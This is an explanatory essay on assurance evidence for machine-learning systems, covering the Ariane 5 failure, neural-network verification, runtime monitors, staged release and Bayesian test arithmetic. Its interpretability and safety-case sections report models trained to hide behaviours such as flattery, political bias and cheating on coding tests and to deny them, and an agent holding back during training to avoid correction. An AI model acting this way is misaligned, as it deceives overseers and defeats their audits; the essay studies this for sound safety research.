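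The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and stored it as a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number passed the limit and the reserve unit shut down. The active unit ran the same software and failed a twentieth of a second later. It then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

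Engineers had analysed this risk and identified seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80%, reasoning that each of the three was either physically limited or far below its limit. This was true for Ariane 4. If the number had peaked at a third of its limit on Ariane 4, for instance, the margin would have looked large, but a fivefold increase would have taken it 67% over the limit.

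The flight record and the design argument failed together because both depended on Ariane 4's trajectory. An assessor who treated them as independent reasons for confidence would have counted the same premise twice. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody compared the new rocket's speed with what the software could handle.

The Inquiry Board concluded that better evidence of either kind could have prevented the loss. Either a statement of the unit's operating limits or a ground test that fed the unit simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory. Engineers had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units fully qualified.

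Checking that parts of the system it didn't require were harmless (innocuity) might also have caught the fault without trajectory data, because Ariane 5 did not require the routine after lift-off. The board recommended switching it off then.

### What proofs about neural networks cover

A formal proof is the strictest kind of design evidence. It shows that a network has a stated property for every input in a stated region, which usually contains far more inputs than anyone could test.

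Suppose a tiny network sets the speed of a pump from a sensor reading x between 0 and 2:

speed = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

An engineer wants to prove that the speed is never negative. A common method is to calculate the range of each term. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the speed lies between −1 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the claim, because it combines the lowest value of one term with the highest value of the other, and no single reading produces both. The engineer therefore splits the readings into two intervals. For readings from 0 to 1, the second term is always 0, so the speed is at least 0. For readings from 1 to 2, the first term is at least 1 and the second at most 1, so the speed is again at least 0, and the two calculations together cover all of the infinitely many readings from 0 to 2.

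Real verifiers use tighter bounds, but the best ones still split difficult problems into cases. Each split can double the number of cases, so a verifier can run out of time on a large network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between 13 verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding an input that violated it in the other 1,182.

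Proofs are most useful when a few numbers describe the whole situation. One set of problems concerns 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Another involves proving, for nine control tasks with two to six variables, that a safety condition holds in every state within stated limits. Such a proof covers every state within those limits, tested or not, but it relies on a mathematical model of how the controlled machine moves, so it applies to the real machine only as far as the model is accurate.

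Proofs about photographs, which have thousands of pixels, cover much smaller regions. A typical proof shows that a classifier's answer stays the same if every pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker. Kaulen trained image classifiers specifically to make such proofs easier, then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per classifier for each of 10,000 test images, in which brightness has 256 levels.

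| Images and permitted change to each pixel | Classified correctly | Proved correct for every permitted change | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Widening the first network made it slightly more accurate but lowered the share of images with a proof, largely because more proof attempts ran out of time. All these networks are much less accurate than ordinary ones. The best CIFAR-10 model that Recht and colleagues tested was right on 98.4% of the original test images.

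Changes of a few brightness levels barely resemble bad weather or new objects. One set of problems represents a robot's moving camera with shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set uses networks that recognise traffic signs. One of these networks identified 96% of German signs but only 82% of Chinese signs, even after its makers removed the Chinese signs with no German equivalent. Solving every problem in the set would not have revealed this drop, because the problems require proofs about small changes to the pixels of particular German images.

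Some researchers model more natural changes by using a second network to generate altered images. In one benchmark, this network slants handwritten digits, and the proof covers every slanted version it can produce within a certain range. The assessor then has to show that the generated digits resemble the ones people write.

Proofs about language are harder still. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that formal methods work only on small networks so far, though it predicts that some properties will become provable in models with billions of parameters. Besides size, another obstacle is that nobody has an adequate mathematical description of how texts can change while keeping their meaning, so an engineer can't easily define the range of inputs that a proof should cover. One benchmark in the competition avoids this problem by using a language model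 to convert each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small classifier takes as input. The proof covers a range for each number that includes several rewordings of a sentence, but it applies only to the classifier.

### Faults that proofs missed and running the network exposed

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. When one verifier in the competition reports a proof and another reports a violation, the organisers run the network on the input that supposedly violates the property. If the violation is real, the proof is wrong. Some benchmarks also contain violations that are deliberately hard to find, to catch verifiers that report a proof when they have only failed to find a violation.

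Eight of the 13 verifiers had at least one result that the organisers counted as wrong or as lacking the required example. The winner had one such result, fourth-placed NeuralSAT had 94, and an unfinished prototype had 955. These totals don't separate false proofs from other errors, but they show that an assessor should ask which verifier produced a proof.

A proof can also hold for the mathematical network but not for the one a company deploys. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In a common number format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 comes out as 0, but doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1. Different hardware may use different orders. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such differences to build networks that behave properly in exact arithmetic but misbehave in a particular computing environment.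 All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to this attack.

Running such a network in the environment where it misbehaves would expose a fault that the proof did not reveal. Szász and colleagues deliberately hid this fault in their networks, so their experiment doesn't show how often rounding causes trouble by accident. A few test runs on the real hardware are still an easy precaution.

### What analysis of a model's internals has found

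Proofs treat a network as a formula. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the parts of that formula do, such as which internal activity represents a topic or leads to a refusal. If they understood the mechanism behind a behaviour, they might be able to predict when it would appear in untested situations.

Much of this work still depends on observing particular cases. An analyst gives the model some prompts, records its internal activity and describes what that activity seems to do, but the description may not hold for other prompts. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to address this problem by proving that a finding about one input also holds for a set of similar inputs, such as paraphrases of a sentence. So far the method works on models about the size of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which are very small by current standards.

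Blind audits test whether internal analysis finds real problems. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model without knowing what to look for. The agent could make ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

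The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its audits with ordinary conversation alone and in 58% with the best additional tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, and it needed no access to the audited model's internals. Tools that examine or alter the internals did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse on average.

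Internal analysis helped in some cases. One model argued against AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. In ordinary conversation, the agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, it succeeded in eight. The tool showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, so the agent knew what to ask about. But with two of the tools that only write prompts, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16.

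The agent often had the right clue but didn't use it. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that fitted only the test cases. The autoencoder revealed features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have done better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect good tool design to matter less as agents improve. However, their models learned each behaviour through brief, narrow training, and behaviours learned this way may leave clearer traces than those that emerge over a model's whole training.

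The value of a clean audit, one that finds nothing, depends on these success rates. The best tool found 87% of the hidden behaviours in the easiest group of models. If an auditor did that well and never raised a false alarm, a clean audit would be about 7.5 times as likely from a model without a hidden behaviour as from a model with one. In the hardest group the average success rate was 22%, and at that rate a clean audit would be only 1.3 times as likely. An assessor can't tell which group a new model resembles.

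### Training data and development records

Ashmore and colleagues argue that training data play the role for a learned component that a written specification plays for conventional software. For example, a network learns to identify stop signs from labelled examples, without being given a definition, so any argument for its safety has to consider those examples.

An assessor can find a danger in the training data before any test. If the images used to train the hospital robot include no closed glass doors, there is no reason to expect the robot to handle them. Finding thousands of glass doors would be encouraging but less conclusive, because the robot might have learned to recognise the warning stickers on them rather than the glass itself. D'Amour and colleagues showed that models trained on the same data can learn different rules.

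Combinations of conditions are a further problem. Suppose that out of 100,000 images, 2% show a corridor at night, 3% a wet floor and 1% a closed glass door. Each condition appears in at least 1,000 images, but if the conditions occur independently, the expected number of images that show all three is only 0.6.

Records of the development process include requirements, design decisions, reviews and changes to the software. They are indirect evidence, because a careful team can still make a mistake, but they can show whether other evidence can be trusted. For example, Ashmore and colleagues require the data used to verify a model to be independent of its training data, and only the records can show whether engineers kept the two separate.

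Suppose engineers try 100 models on the same 5,000 test images and report the best score. If every model's true accuracy is 85%, the scores will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. If the models' errors were independent, the best score would be about 1.3 points too high on average. To correct for this, a reader needs to know about the other 99 models as well as the winning score.

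Reviews also find many faults. The Ariane board noted that reviews in a programme of that size deal with thousands of problems and potential failures. The Ariane reviews missed the fatal one partly because the reasons for leaving three variables unprotected were hard to find among the many documents and did not appear in the code. The board recommended that outside reviewers take part and examine the substance of each argument, rather than check that someone had done the required verification.

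### Whether anyone can understand a learned component well enough

Bloomfield and Rushby hold that engineers cannot currently understand machine learning systems well enough for strong assurance. In a well-engineered conventional program, an engineer can trace each part back to a requirement or explain why it is harmless. Training adjusts a network's values until its outputs fit the examples, and nobody can say which requirement a particular value serves. Engineers would therefore have almost no basis for checking that a value is harmless. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to trust learned components as little as possible and to surround them with guards, simpler components that engineers can check separately.

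Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI", which have been described as speculative, call for a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a proof that the AI system's behaviour meets the specification within that model. Supporters argue that such a proof can establish what a system will do without anyone explaining each value in the network. They also expect AI to do much of the work of writing the models and proofs.

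The verification competition gives this position some support. Its nine control tasks are a small version of the proposal, since each combines a learned controller with a model of its surroundings and a safety condition. The second-place verifier, Vibecheck, was "vibe-coded", meaning its makers had an AI write it from instructions in ordinary language. It scored 97% of the winner's points in the main track and had no incorrect results, so verification software may improve quickly.

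Even with better software, engineers would still need to describe the system's environment accurately. A flawless proof that the alignment number stayed below 32,767 on an Ariane 4 flight would have been useless for Ariane 5. A rocket's trajectory is fairly easy to calculate, but a model of a city street would have to include children, cyclists and road works. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, recommend causal models of both the system and its environment, so that engineers can argue more rigorously that their safety requirements are complete and consistent. They accept that some uncertainty will remain because both are complex, and advise engineers to keep revising the argument.

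Supporters of interpretability dispute that networks are inherently opaque. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* points out that researchers have already found interpretable circuits and regular patterns in language and image models. On this view, people can't yet understand some of what is in a network because their tools are still limited. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so its business depends on this being true, but the discoveries it cites are real.

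For large models and very low failure rates, the evidence favours Bloomfield and Rushby's judgement. No proof covers the conditions in which people use a large language model, and the auditing agent missed most of the hidden behaviours in the harder models. Their judgement is too broad for small controllers with a few inputs, because verifiers can already check some of these controllers in every state within stated limits.

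How much of a model an analyst needs to understand also depends on the claim that the evidence has to support. An analyst who finds the mechanism behind one dangerous behaviour has a good reason not to release the model, even without understanding the rest of the network. To show that a model contains no such mechanism, the analyst would have to understand nearly all of it, or have a method that reliably finds such mechanisms anywhere in the network.

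## Limiting and monitoring the conditions a system works in

An engineer who can't predict how a system will behave in new conditions can try to keep it out of those conditions, or have something safer take over when it enters them. The hospital with the glass doors could prop them open, or have the robot stop and call for help whenever its camera shows something unfamiliar.

Let u be the share of use that falls outside the tested conditions, and m the share of those situations that a monitor misses. Even if the system fails in every situation the monitor misses,

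failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in tested conditions + u × m + failures of the fallback

If tests put the first term below 0.1%, 2% of use falls outside the tested conditions, and the monitor misses a tenth of that, the first two terms come to at most 0.3%. The system can remain a black box, but u, m and the fallback each need evidence.

### Writing down an operating domain and enforcing it

To enforce an operating domain, engineers have to turn it into conditions that a machine can check while the system runs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) does this for a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The domain has four conditions: the runway has its usual markings, the aircraft is within the approach cone of exactly one runway, the whole runway is visible, and there is clear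 daylight without fog or rain. The cone is a set of numerical ranges. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and roll no more than 10 degrees to either side.

A program simple enough for engineers to verify can compare these ranges with readings from satellite navigation and motion sensors. Writing the ranges down also exposed a problem with the training images, 36% of which lay outside the cone. But the dataset had no information about weather, so the monitor checked only the cone and would pass a foggy image that broke the fourth condition.

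Even if every check works, the checks miss conditions that nobody listed. Suppose the second hospital's list covers corridor width, floor slope, lighting and crowding. A corridor with a closed glass door can pass all four checks. Hodge and colleagues distinguish situations outside the domain from two kinds of gap inside it: situations that the training data cover poorly, and situations that the model learned wrongly. Checking whether a situation is inside the domain catches neither kind of gap. Dario and colleagues add that engineers often use machine learning because nobody can fully specify the task's conditions, which also makes a complete list hard to write.

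Operating limits work best when safety depends on something easy to measure. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. Conventional navigation software can track its position and conventional guidance software can turn it back, whatever the learned software commands. Designers can sometimes change a product to make such limits possible. For instance, a driverless shuttle on an isolated track doesn't need to recognise cars and pedestrians, but it can't serve ordinary streets.

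### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detectors flag unfamiliar inputs without needing a list of conditions. They score each input by how closely it resembles the training data, and a score beyond a threshold triggers a response, such as alerting a person or switching to a simpler mode. A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also wrongly flags more of the familiar ones.

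In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 22 detectors on images of small items falling through an industrial sorting machine. They trained networks to classify certain foods, such as 12 varieties of wheat, and then showed them other items. The table gives the share of unfamiliar items that the detectors missed. GRAM, the best detector, examines patterns of activity inside the network, while the simplest uses only the network's confidence in its answer.

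| Unfamiliar items | GRAM, rejecting 5% of familiar items | GRAM, rejecting 1% | Confidence, rejecting 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other foods | 36% | 55% | 88% |
| Non-food items, such as glass and stones | 20% | 37% | 83% |
| Unrelated photographs | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| Corrupted or artificial images | 0.4% | 2% | 80% |

GRAM was excellent at detecting images unlike anything the machine would normally process, but much worse at detecting unfamiliar items that resembled familiar ones. Some of its mistakes would surprise a person. In an almond-sorting task, with a threshold that rejected 5% of familiar items, it accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts.

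When most inputs are familiar, even a good detector can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 items on a belt are foreign foods. At the 1% setting, GRAM would catch about 45 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. At the 5% setting, it would catch 64 and raise about 5,000. A food company might accept the waste, but a person who had to check each alarm would soon stop taking them seriously.

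*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why detectors built on a classifier make such mistakes. A classifier learns only what separates its own classes. One that distinguishes cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has the feature it uses to tell the two animals apart. A classifier may also have low confidence in a familiar image because the image is ambiguous. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so it never needed to learn how dogs differ from cats. When they then showed it dogs, a common detector scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from the familiar images, where guessing scores 0.5.

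A detector's success rate is also effects evidence, measured on unfamiliar inputs that somebody chose. Li and colleagues found that tuning a detector to the features that best exposed one set of unfamiliar images made it worse at detecting others. Hodge and colleagues describe a large vision-language model that recognised hard cases with over 90% accuracy when it was given the names of the unfamiliar classes. Such a detector is useful if engineers can name what might turn up, which they can't do for hazards nobody has thought of.

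### Do the alarms coincide with the errors?

An unfamiliar input may be harmless. Hodge and colleagues mention a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, which should work normally under black ones even though a detector might flag them as unfamiliar. Systems can also make errors on familiar inputs, so an assessor needs to know how many errors the detector's alarms prevent.

Dario and colleagues measured this with three monitors. One checked the approach cone. Another compared each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and number of edges with the training images. The last looked for internal activity unlike that seen when the network was right. On 2,212 ordinary test images, the network made errors on about 20%. Their figures give these rates:

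| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Good images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach cone | 20% | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 19% | 20% | 19% |
| Internal activity | 11% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 41% | 48% | 39% |

Together, the three monitors caught half the errors by rejecting 41% of the images, while rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Among the images that passed all three monitors, the error rate was still about 18%. The internal monitor did roughly twice as well as chance, and the other two were barely better than chance. The cone check is a poor predictor of errors, but it is still useful because it keeps the aircraft within the conditions that its safety case covers.

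The image-property monitor was more useful on images the researchers had deliberately degraded. In thick artificial fog it caught 96% of the errors, but it rejected 95% of all images to do so. With a moderate blur like frosted glass, it caught only 16% of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

Some errors leave a monitor little to examine. *TRIM* (2026) points out that when an object detector misses something, it may produce no candidate detection, and so no confidence score to check. For example, a self-driving car can fail to detect a pedestrian while its confidence scores for all the objects it has detected are high.

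### Guards and fallbacks

A guard checks what the system is about to do. In the usual arrangement, a main channel proposes an action, a checker approves or rejects it, and a fallback takes over after a rejection. For a self-driving car, the steps might be:

1. The perception software turns camera, radar and laser signals into a map of nearby objects and their movements.
2. The main channel proposes moving into the left lane.
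3. The checker uses the map and the laws of motion to calculate whether the gap is large enough.
4. If it is too small, the fallback keeps the car in its lane or brakes.

Engineers can write the checker as conventional software and verify its calculations, so the main channel can be completely opaque. But the checker relies on the map of the vehicle's surroundings, and if learned perception software produced that map and left out a cyclist, the checker will approve a turn into the cyclist's path. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that a checker of this kind can't provide strong assurance, because its calculations may be correct but based on an incorrect map.

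They give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact as she walked her bicycle across the road. The software changed her classification from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and kept changing it, so it never correctly predicted her path. A checker with the same information would not have predicted it either.

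A guard can avoid learned perception by using simpler data, such as radar echoes from anything large ahead, and braking when something is too close. Such a guard may brake unnecessarily for a cardboard box, and it covers few hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted accidents into 37 categories, and tests in which automatic emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

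Nuclear plants reduce this problem with layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in when conditions drift towards a boundary, and a highly assured shutdown system acts if both fail. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar arrangement for cars, in which a second, different perception system would prevent most dangerous situations, so the crude emergency guard would rarely have to act. This second layer only has to make emergency stops rare enough to tolerate. Bloomfield and Rushby don't multiply the layers' failure rates, because the two perception systems may fail on the same difficult inputs, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did.

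They also suggest giving a car several simple guards, each for a narrower range of conditions. Radar and hard braking might suit dense traffic, while a fast road might need longer-range cameras and a guard that slows the car early. Another component then has to recognise which conditions the car is in, and that component needs strong assurance too.

More elaborate monitors have had mixed results. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors on a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. Safety monitors that ignored the reasoning flagged at most four of nine unsafe plans. Some monitors that checked whether the plan matched the reasoning flagged five or six, but they also raised false alarms on 28 to 44 of the 91 safe plans. Nine unsafe plans are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. Checking for a match also can't catch a dangerous plan that follows from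 equally dangerous reasoning.

### When stopping is not safe

Stopping is usually a good fallback for the hospital robot, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, and Ariane 5's reserve unit shut down just when the rocket needed it. A car that brakes hard on a fast road may be hit from behind. Even a nuclear shutdown can be complex and require expert operators.

A stopped system can also endanger people without touching them. Bloomfield and Rushby note that San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders, and cars that stalled during the city's blackout added to the congestion. Handing control to a person works only if the person is alert and has enough time to understand the situation.

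When false alarms are frequent, a small risk from each use of the fallback adds up to a large one. Suppose a monitor stops a car needlessly once every 100 miles, and one such stop in 10,000 causes an injury. Needless stops alone would then cause one injury crash per million miles, more than the total rate of about 0.7 for Waymo's cars. Real alarms trigger the fallback in unfamiliar conditions, where it may have no test record either.

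### Releasing a system in stages

A company can also expose the system to new conditions gradually. It might run ten robots in one hospital, then a hundred across five, and fix whatever goes wrong before each expansion. Each stage gives the company a record of how the robots perform in conditions that nobody had tested before.

Releasing a system in stages means that an early failure harms fewer people, and engineers can repair the fault before the system reaches everybody else. But it doesn't make a failure less likely if nobody learns anything along the way. If a robot has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an observer has no other reason for confidence in it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives it an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing, then an even chance of 2,000 more, and so on. After ten doublings it would have run for about a million hours, and the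 chance of getting that far without a failure is 1 in 1,024. The formula gives the same figure for a single large release that runs for the same number of hours.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a version called bootstrapping, which begins with strong confidence from the design. An aircraft system may need a billion safe hours over the life of the whole fleet but only 100,000 in its first year. They calculate that, with that prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing could support the first year, and each year's record would help support the next.

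The safety researcher Philip Koopman criticizes bootstrapping because the first users carry more of the risk. He also rejects bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that bootstrapping is ethical if the risk is already tolerable on the first day and later experience only lowers the estimated risk. This is a good answer for passengers who know they are early adopters, but less satisfying for pedestrians, who did not choose to share the road with the first cars.

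A stage provides evidence only about the conditions it includes, but companies can learn more from each stage by recording unusual events. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes monitors for automated vehicles that save unfamiliar scenes so that engineers can retrain the perception software on them. The first evaluation of this approach was only qualitative.

Clymer and colleagues propose limiting an AI system's release to a fixed period, after which the developer must make the safety case again. Auditors would watch for evidence against the case during that period and could revoke approval. This helps with gradual changes, such as users collectively finding ways around a model's safeguards that the testers missed. Risk still accumulates across periods, so ten consecutive periods with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each have a total risk of about 1%.

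### Deciding whether conditions have changed

Before expanding, a company needs to know whether the last stage went worse than the tests predicted. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) describes an alarm that ignores harmless changes. It sounds when the lowest plausible error rate in use exceeds the highest plausible error rate in the original tests by more than a chosen tolerance. If the highest plausible rate in the tests is 6% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the alarm sounds once the lowest plausible rate in use exceeds 11%. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set limit, however often somebody checks the results.

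This method requires the right answers for at least some of the cases the system handles in use. A collision is obvious at once, but a wrong diagnosis may take months to emerge. Small changes are also hard to detect, and Priye and colleagues' monitor missed most of them.

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to detect changed conditions without needing right answers. A program pairs each new episode, such as an aircraft taxiing down a runway, with an old one and guesses which is newer. If nothing has changed, it will be right half the time on average. A score starts at 1 and is multiplied by about 1.46 after each correct guess and about 0.54 after each wrong one. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 100. If conditions stay the same, the chance of an alarm is at most 1%.

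Thirteen correct guesses in a row would set off the alarm. But the score tends to grow only if the program is right more than about 62% of the time, so a subtle change might never trigger it. Luo and colleagues guarantee the false-alarm rate but explain that nobody can guarantee how soon a change will be detected. They designed the method for gradual changes over many episodes, such as a sensor wearing out, and not for sudden events such as a child running into the road.

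### Training that continues after release

A developer can also keep correcting the system while people use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) includes this in a hypothetical argument that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company would not sabotage the work. During training, two AI systems debate an answer and a human judge rewards the winner, in a game designed so that honesty is the best strategy. Training continues after release to keep the error rate below a limit as the questions change.

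The claim applies only to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do little damage. Buhl and colleagues take the definition from Christiano. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost and k the delay before retraining takes effect. If ρk is small compared with everything at stake, and the training rewards exactly the right behaviour, the total loss over T decisions compared with an ideal system can be kept to roughly

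ρ × k × √T

Four times as many decisions would double this bound, so the bound on the average loss per decision would halve. Suppose software approves invoices, its worst mistake costs £50, and retraining takes effect after 200 decisions. Then ρk is £50 × 200, or £10,000, which a large firm could absorb. If one mistake could send £100 million to a thief, even retraining after every decision would be too late to prevent that loss.

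Buhl and colleagues try to keep ρ small by restricting the agent. It works in an offline data centre for a limited time, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research report. The developers then reset the data centre. The report still leaves the data centre, so the claim that the stakes are low depends on how people use the results. A false finding about a minor experiment would waste some time, but a false finding that a safety method works could affect every later model.

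The argument also requires evidence that the model isn't holding back during training to avoid correction, and nobody yet knows how to get that evidence robustly. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong case of this kind today. Continued training makes the original test results out of date, as it does for weapons that learn in the field.

Staged release and continued training both depend on surviving the first serious error. Clymer and colleagues use the term "black swans" for inputs too rare to appear in testing but common enough to occur in use. Suppose one request in 10 million makes a model do something terrible. A first stage of a million requests has about a 10% chance of including one, while a full release of a billion would include about 100. If each failure causes limited harm, developers can investigate the first and prevent most of the rest, but if the first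 is an irreversible catastrophe, a gradual release only postpones it. Monitoring can still help if milder failures come first, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby recommend watching for near misses even in systems that must not fail.

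## Combining design evidence with test results

Engineers usually have some reason to believe that a self-driving car is safe before it carries its first passenger. They may have verified a simple emergency brake, for example, or tested the software in millions of simulated journeys. A clean record on the road strengthens that belief, and an assessor can use Bayesian statistics to calculate by how much. The assessor states a starting belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and updates it with the test results.

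The prior is hard to state. An engineer may be able to justify 90% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, but a standard calculation also needs a probability for every other possible rate, and she has no evidence for those. Analysts often fill the gap with a mathematically convenient curve. Zhao and colleagues object that the curve adds unjustified assumptions, which can dominate the result when the record contains few or no failures.

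Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only the claim the engineer can defend. The analyst considers every prior consistent with that claim and reports the lowest confidence any of them yields.

### The least favourable prior

Let ε be the failure rate that the designers aimed for, and p a higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before the new tests begin, that the true failure rate is no higher than ε. This confidence is based on design evidence and other tests.

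For a failure-free record, the least favourable prior has just two possible rates. It places all of θ exactly at ε because, of all the systems that meet the design goal, one at ε is the least likely to produce a clean record. It places the remaining 1 − θ just above p because, of all the systems that are too dangerous, one just above p is the most likely to produce a clean record. The record then does as little as possible to separate the good systems from the bad ones. After n clean trials,

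confidence that the rate is at most p = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues applied this to RAND's question of how far a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. They set p at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε at a hundredth of that. Being 95% confident that the fleet meets the design goal means odds of 19 to 1 in its favour. An assessor who starts 90% confident already has odds of 9 to 1, so the clean record only has to roughly double them, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts 10% confident has odds of 1 to 9 and has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

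The formula gives these distances for other starting points:

| Confidence before road testing that the fleet meets the design goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

RAND's 275 million miles is almost what an assessor with even odds would need, although the two kinds of confidence mean different things. Strong design evidence can therefore cut the required driving by about three-quarters. For less demanding targets, the remaining testing is easily practical. If the makers of the hospital robot could justify 90% confidence in a collision rate below one in 10,000 trips, they would need only about 830 collision-free trips, instead of 3,000, to support a claim of one in 1,000.

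The method is strict in two other ways. It never supports a claim of a failure rate below ε, however long the fleet drives without a failure, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in a lower rate. It also requires much more driving after a failure. To support a claim of about four deaths per billion miles after one death, a fleet with θ = 0.9 would have to drive 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under an ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts with no preference among rates.

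This is because a death changes which prior is least favourable. That prior might now assign the 90% probability to the car being so safe that it would almost never kill anyone, so a death strongly suggests that the car is not that safe. Zhao and colleagues warn that the least favourable prior also depends on the question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence that the failure rate is below a limit can give an over-optimistic estimate of the average rate.

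### Moving to a second city

Suppose the fleet has driven its 69 million clean miles in city A, and the company wants to start service in city B. Let φ be the assessor's confidence that the failure rate in B is no higher than in A. Regulators already use judgements of this kind. For example, American medical-device rules let a manufacturer argue that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one.

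With θ stated for city A and φ for the comparison, the least favourable prior has three cases:

| Case | Probability before testing | Failure rate in A | Failure rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car meets its goal in both cities | θ + φ − 1 | ε | ε |
| The car is too dangerous in both | 1 − θ | Just above p | Just above p |
| The car is nearly perfect in A but too dangerous in B | 1 − φ | Almost 0 | Just above p |

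If θ is 0.9 and φ is 0.8, the three cases start with probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20%. The clean miles in A roughly halve the probability of the second case relative to the first. Only driving in B can make the third case less likely, because a car that is nearly perfect in A would have a clean record in A whether or not it is safe in B.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how many clean miles the fleet would need in B to reach 95% confidence that it matches human drivers there. If φ is 1, it needs none, because every mile in A counts as a mile in B. If φ is 0.99, it needs about 19 million, so one percentage point of doubt adds more than a quarter of the original distance. If φ is 0.8, it needs about 170 million.

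The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles needed in A, even though the company started there with no road record. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessment of B starts from weaker confidence. The assessment of A began with 90% confidence that the car met its design goal there, but for B the assessor has stated only 80% confidence that the car is no less safe than in A. If the design argument also covers B, the assessor can state θ for B directly, without relying on A, and needs no more than 69 million miles there.

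More driving in A can't make up for a low φ. By the same formula, a clean record in A can never raise confidence about B above

(θ + φ − 1) / θ

until the fleet drives in B. With θ = 0.9, this limit is about 99% for a φ of 0.99 but only 78% for a φ of 0.8. To reach 95% from driving in A alone, φ has to be above about 0.955. Extra miles in A can even count against B. At φ = 0.8, once the fleet has driven about 360 million clean miles in A, every further 100 miles there add about one mile to the distance needed in B, because so perfect a record begins to suggest that A is unusually easy.

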